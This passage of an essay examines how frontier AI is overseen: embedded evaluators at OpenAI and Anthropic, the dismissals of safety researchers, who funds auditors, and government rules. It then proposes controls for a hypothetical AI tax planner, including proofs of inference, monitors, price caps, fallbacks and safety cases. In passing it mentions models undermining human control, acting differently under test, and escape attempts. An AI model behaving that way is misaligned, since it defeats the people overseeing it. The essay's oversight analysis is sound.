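The details of METR's access come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Most of Apollo's terms come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

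*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods people use to control them, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or practical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable because readers who know what an auditor could not see can give its report less weight.

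The other three organisations have narrower jobs or different readers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

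Several safety researchers told NPR that this falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

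Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because an assessor with access only to material on agreed questions mostly can't stumble on a problem nobody asked about, the way an ordinary employee can.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger, but it leaves out one of the haulier's questions. According to Clubic, Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, access and the freedom to publish. It does not list consequences for an unfavourable report. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank regulator sends its own examiners and can order the bank to change. METR was invited by Anthropic, and if it reports a serious danger, only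 publicity and Anthropic's own judgement will make the company act.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR, which has the highest of the three levels of access Reuters describes. SecureBio has the lowest, at which evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of their trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

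### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who rely on employees for information need those employees to feel safe talking. By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had led the paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, and both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

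OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

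The three deny sharing confidential information. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said he had removed company secrets from a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and had permission to discuss it with the outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, who helped METR with its investigation and now works there, denies leaking anything confidential to reporters.

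Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and never removed it when she asked, and she reported a sensitive message she had opened by mistake. OpenAI said it did not object to the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not published the specific violations. Messages that have disappeared can't show whether there was a leak. A company may legitimately fire someone who gives away its designs, but employees who see colleagues fired after talking to evaluators, and don't know what rule those colleagues broke, have good reason to say less. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and he wants companies to write clear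 rules for contact with auditors. Such rules would also protect OpenAI's secrets, because its employees would know what they must not say.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI still works with METR, which is one of the four organisations in the November programme, but the broader fear that evaluators would get limited access looks justified.

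### Who pays the evaluators

METR told NPR that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it needs the companies' permission to study unreleased models, and it uses some of their products without paying for all the computing power. METR says this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of these companies' employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, where people with the right skills have often worked for a developer or alongside one.

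Accenture's position looks more like Andersen's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm to embed evaluators, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of the programming agent Claude Code and has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote AI to other companies, so an unfavourable report could cost it more than the evaluation contract. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

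Koivula and Tlaie proposed such a pool in 2025. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of what it invests in general-purpose AI, so a company investing $100 billion a year would pay $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Their proposal also calls for rotating assessors who work with a single company and protecting those who report interference. This resembles the Gujarat experiment, except that the researchers there drew the auditors at random. A random draw is harder for a company to influence than a committee, which might learn which assessors the contributors prefer.

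A developer also has little influence over researchers who examine its models without an invitation. These researchers can choose their own questions, but they can usually only query the public version of a model. Freedom to Tinker reports that many speakers at a 2024 workshop called for laws to protect such researchers.

### What governments require

Kokotajlo told NPR that only legal mandates would shift the balance of power towards evaluators, and that these would also have to specify how extensive the evaluations must be. Illinois has moved in this direction with an audit requirement for frontier AI. But if developers can choose and pay the auditor and decide what the auditor sees, Illinois could end up with reports like those in Gujarat before the experiment.

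California relies mainly on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how much they use outside evaluators. Developers don't have to use outside evaluators, and those that do can choose them and negotiate their pay and other terms. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as a developer failing to follow its published plan.

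The act also protects some employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so an employee who takes a concern to one of them can't count on the same protection.

Lawsuits are another way to get information, because a court can order a company to hand over documents that no evaluator has managed to negotiate access to, though usually only after the harm has happened. California sued OpenAI in November, and attorney general Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, ITPro reports.

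The European Union has gone furthest. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The developer does not choose or hire these experts, and could lose access to the European market if the evaluation goes badly. The Act does not require developers to hire an outside evaluator themselves, though a voluntary code of practice calls for one in some cases. The Commission still has to decide to use its powers and find experts who understand the models.

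In the United States, the federal government relies on voluntary promises from AI companies. In an accord signed at the White House in September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia each pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because the accord is voluntary, each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate the auditor's access, and it faces no legal penalty if the auditor finds something wrong. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November programme, and Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies it. If four pilots on OpenAI's own terms are enough, the accord is a weak requirement.

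None of these arrangements would be enough for the planner, because the government would operate it. A ministry that appoints the planner's auditor is like a Gujarat factory hiring its own, and an ordinary regulator answers to the same government. The legislature would do better to have auditors drawn at random from qualified institutes, including foreign ones, and to pay them from a fund that ministers can't cut. It could also pass a law in advance that ends a tax if it fails its audit, so the haulier wouldn't have to wait for the ministry to admit a mistake about wood stoves.

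## Confirming, limiting and correcting the system in operation

Auditors examine the planner periodically, but the haulier pays taxes that the planner sets between audits. The auditors' report helps her only if the planner behaves the same way in use as it did during the audit.

### Volkswagen and Knight Capital

American regulators approved Volkswagen's diesel cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory, through a fixed sequence of speeds. The engine software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and then applied the full emissions controls. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

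Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars had the software.

Investigators had to measure cars in ordinary use to expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Comparing programs would not have revealed it, because the cars on the road ran the same software as the cars in the laboratory. Auditors can check the planner in a similar way by recomputing the taxes on real sales, without announcing which sales they will check.

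An approved system can also fail because the program running is not the one that was approved. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began installing new software on its eight servers but missed one. On 1 August, old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Comparing the software on the servers would have revealed the problem before trading opened.

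### A fingerprint for the planner

Auditors can let outsiders make such a comparison by publishing a cryptographic commitment. They run the planner's code and all the numbers in its neural networks through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one number in the file gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same string. The string therefore identifies the program without revealing it.

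In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) explain why publishing the rules is not enough. A person picked for a tax inspection may still wonder whether an official singled them out. Showing everyone the full details of each decision could expose private data or help tax cheats. Instead, the authority can commit to its rules in advance and then prove, for each decision, that those rules produced the result. Kroll and colleagues call the goal procedural regularity, meaning that the authority applies its announced rules to everyone in the same way.

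Secure hardware is one way to link a decision to the fingerprint. A chip with a secret key from its manufacturer loads the planner, computes its fingerprint and signs each tax together with that fingerprint. This is fast, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that people have to trust the chip's maker and its design. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted such keys from Intel chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack required physical access to the machine, which the ministry that runs the planner would have.

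### Proving a calculation without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof can convince anyone that a committed program produced a certain result without revealing the program or the private data, and it needs no special chip. Most of a neural network's computation is adding up products, so the ministry mainly has to prove that huge sums are correct. Many systems do this with the sumcheck protocol.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the ministry claims that they add up to 10. The formula 3 + x − 2y gives all four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check goes as follows:

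1. The ministry adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 4 + 2x. The checker confirms that this gives 4 when x is 0 and 6 when x is 1, which makes 10.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, for which 4 + 2x is 14.
3. The ministry puts x = 5 into the original formula and sends 8 − 2y. The checker confirms that this gives 8 when y is 0 and 6 when y is 1, which makes 14.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7, for which 8 − 2y is −6, and confirms that the original formula also gives −6 when x is 5 and y is 7.

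If the ministry claimed a total of 11, it would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 4 + 3x. That equals the true formula only when x is 0, so with a random x the ministry almost always has to defend another false number, which the checker detects in the last step. Checking the total of a billion numbers takes only about 30 rounds. In a real proof, the checker doesn't need the whole formula, because the commitment lets the ministry reveal one of the formula's values and prove that it hasn't changed anything. Further steps keep private numbers hidden.

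### What the proofs cost

*Beyond Training* (2026) concluded in September that proofs for the most advanced models cost orders of magnitude too much for commercial use, and that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. The costs are falling quickly. Xia and colleagues report that an earlier system took nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In November, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a proof for a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). It took 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents.

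That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If every tax needed this much work, proving ten million taxes a day would take about 10,700 such processors and cost $640,000 a day. A government could afford that, but each proof would take a minute and a half, which is too long for shoppers to wait at the till, so the proofs would have to come after the sales.

Solberg's system has two other limitations that would affect the planner. It does not hide the model, so about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret one. It also proves a whole-number version of the model, whose most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. Auditors would have to examine this version, because the proofs do not cover the original. Anthropic's FlashProve, as Solberg describes it, hides the model and works with one of about 400 billion parameters. But by default each proof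 checks only one token, and the system does not detect when the operator has cut an answer short.

Verification methods that need less computing also check less of the model's computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking only the units on a path through the network. Committing to the computation takes about 6 milliseconds and verification about 12, while an older system needed 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters.

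The ministry could also prove that the approved program set a random one in 1,000 of its taxes, if someone else chose the sample after the ministry had committed to the results. If an unapproved program set 1 percent of the day's taxes, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. If the unapproved program set only the 100 taxes paid by a minister's friend, the sample would miss all of them about 90 percent of the time, so people should also be able to demand a proof for a particular sale.

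### Sameness, goodness and updates

These methods prove that the planner is the one the auditors approved, but they do not prove that it is a good one. If the approved planner has the wrong objective, the ministry can supply a valid proof for every harmful tax. Kroll and colleagues likewise note that procedural regularity does not guarantee that the rules are good policy. The proofs also do not show that the hospital figures and other data are true.

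An update gives the planner a new fingerprint, so the approval no longer applies. Some evidence may carry over, such as the proof about the cap on the bread tax if engineers retrain only the neural network. Test results for the old network may be weak evidence about the new one. Xia and colleagues describe systems that can prove an operator retrained a model on the declared data, though each training step takes about a thousand times longer to prove than to run. Auditors could use such a proof to check what the ministry did to the planner, but not how this changed the planner's objective.

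The safest rule is to keep the old version running until auditors have approved the new one, including when the planner writes its own updates. If an update fixes a security hole that attackers are already using, keeping the old version running is risky, so the ministry would need a simpler system to run until the auditors finish.

### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described how to use a program that nobody can fully verify. His Simplex design has two controllers, a complex one that performs well and a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally runs the system. A monitor, also simple and verified, switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it. Sha's examples include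 the Boeing 777, which backed up its advanced flight controls with controls based on those of the older 747.

Timing the switch is the hard part. Suppose the planner's taxes affect how much insulin importers keep in stock, and the simple controller just restores the old taxes. If new deliveries arrive ten days after the old taxes return, the monitor has to switch while more than ten days of stock remain. Engineers need a model of insulin deliveries to set that threshold, but such a model is much easier to build and check than one of the whole economy.

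Limits on the planner's taxes also work only if it has no other way to affect the world. A planner that could send emails might get around a tax cap by persuading a supplier to raise prices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company learned from the attack on Hugging Face not to rely on isolation alone. OpenAI has since cut its training systems off from the internet, and it repeatedly has its strongest models try to get out.

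### A cap of 2 percent a week

Suppose the monitor blocks any adjustment that would raise a price by more than 2 percent in a week. Over four weeks, the planner can raise the price by at most 8.2 percent, since 1.02^4 is about 1.082. Over a year, it can raise the price by a factor of about 2.8 (1.02^52), so a €2 loaf could cost €5.60. The cap gives people time to find and correct a fault, but it does not stop a slow drift that nobody investigates.

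The longer a review takes, the tighter the cap should be. If auditors need four weeks to find and stop a serious error, and households can bear a rise of 5 percent, the cap should be about 1.2 percent a week. If auditors need half a year, the cap should be about 0.19 percent a week, and the planner could hardly respond to anything.

An additional limit of 10 percent a year would stop the drift in its fifth week, and a person would then have to decide whether the price should keep rising. Even a justified increase after a bad harvest would have to wait for that decision. If the 2 percent cap also applied to price cuts, undoing a 20 percent overcharge would take about nine weeks, so the monitor should always allow a return to a tax that people have already approved.

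### Appeals, trials and renewal

The people who pay a tax may notice an error in it before the auditors do. Australian tribunals upheld objections to Robodebt, but their rulings didn't change the scheme. To avoid repeating this, a successful appeal against the planner should correct the tax for everyone in the same position. If the haulier shows that wood stoves caused the asthma attributed to diesel, other diesel buyers should get refunds too.

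If people appealed against one in 10,000 of the planner's ten million daily taxes, a tribunal would receive 1,000 cases a day and need 200 officials, each deciding five. A firm that receives a subsidy by mistake has no reason to appeal, and Kroll and colleagues write that people who check the decisions made about them are a poor safeguard against errors in their favour, or against unfairness that appears only when someone compares many people.

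Trying the planner in one region first would limit the damage from problems that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller trial of this kind, in which the company gave some of its staff access to a model built for long tasks and the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

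A regional trial can still give false reassurance. Shoppers can cross the border to avoid a bad tax, and the region can import whatever it runs short of. Neither would work if the whole country used the planner. Firms that hope to profit from a national planner may also behave unusually well during the trial. Expanding in several steps, with a new decision before each one, would be sensible.

The law could also end the planner's authority every four years unless the legislature votes to renew it. Supporters would then have to show that the planner was still working. Without an expiry date, opponents would have to win a vote to stop the planner, even if most of the evidence was against it.

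### Something to fall back on

A vote to stop the planner is of little use if nothing can replace it. Returning to an older system can also be dangerous, as Knight Capital found. Its engineers tried to stop the losses by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

Parson's version of the planner would be easier to replace than a Soviet-style planning office, because buyers and sellers still agree on prices themselves. The fallback could be the last table of taxes the legislature approved and a small tax office that can update it. The government could test this fallback by running one randomly chosen region on it for a month each year.

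### Dependence on the planner

People may gradually lose the ability to run the economy without the planner, or even to judge whether it is doing well. After twenty years, the old tax officials would have retired, factories would depend on the planner's subsidies, and young economists would have learned the subject from its models.

John Danaher, who teaches law at the University of Galway, called rule by algorithm "algocracy" in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that public decisions are legitimate partly because people can take part in them and understand the reasons for them. Algorithms may produce better results while leaving people less able to participate or understand. Danaher considered resisting such systems and finding ways to keep people involved, but doubted that either would fully solve the problem.

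In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over more of the work, these institutions have less reason to listen to people. People could lose most of their power through a series of steps that may each look sensible, without any AI seizing it.

One reply to the claim that a planner must reduce people's control is that nobody controls a market either. Parson notes that the planner would put outcomes under unified control that now emerge from countless separate decisions, and might make them explainable and accountable. People who dislike the planner's discount rate could at least campaign to change it. This is a good answer, but it assumes that they can still tell how the discount rate affects them.

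People already depend on electricity grids that no country could switch off for a month, but thousands of engineers know how to run and repair a grid, and other people can check their work. Depending on an AI planner would be safer if people also knew how to run and repair it, and others could check their work. This is a reason to keep the tax office and an independent statistics office even when they seem unnecessary.

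Returning a region to the old taxes for a month each year would also measure how dependent the country has become on the planner. If the month reduces the region's output by 1 percent, the legislature can reasonably stop the planner over a fault that reduces output by 3 percent. If the month reduces it by 30 percent, the legislature will probably put up with the same fault. Finance ministers would be tempted to cut funding for the exercise because it brings no benefit in a year when the planner works well. Kulveit and colleagues are right that ways of stopping a system are of little use if nobody in power has a reason to use them.

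### Putting the evidence into one argument

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

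A safety case starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the planner, the main claim might be that a pricing fault in the first region will not cause serious hardship before people can correct it. It could depend on these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The approved program sets the taxes | Fingerprint and proofs for sampled sales | A sale without a valid proof |
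| It cannot raise a price by more than 2 percent a week | Formal proof of the cap | Shops that report false prices |
| Auditors will find a serious fault within three weeks | Drills in which they search for planted faults | A planted fault that takes them six weeks |
| The old taxes can return within another week | The latest month on the fallback | A delay in that month |
| Households can bear an 8.2 percent rise | Household surveys | A recession |

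Even if the planner's objective is wrong, these claims together support a conclusion that none of them could support alone. But one false claim can defeat the argument. If each of the five had an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 77 percent. The argument also covers only harm from higher prices, so it would not rule out, for instance, the planner slowly putting a town's only employer out of business.

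On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar approach for training AI. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover how people use a model after training.

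The proposal has some strong provisions, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must reply. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and a new problem that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause all affected runs. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to wider use.

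Apollo Research's work at OpenAI will test claims of this kind. Mowshowitz reports that these include the claims that training did not reward the models for undermining human control and that strong tests do not provoke them to try.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's proposal but worries that it lists risks one by one. A list covers only the dangers its writers think of, and he doubts that completing this one would make a sufficiently advanced AI safe. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, since all the vetoes OpenAI lists belong to management.

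A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The year before, BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod that left about 40 percent of the hazards it identified unresolved. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with a thirty-year record was safe anyway.

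Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with the students' missile programs, has argued that people who try to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She recommends that they look for ways it could be unsafe. OpenAI's written dissent is a step in that direction, but its author works for OpenAI. A rival institute should write the planner's dissent, and the legislature could pay that institute a bonus for every serious fault it finds.
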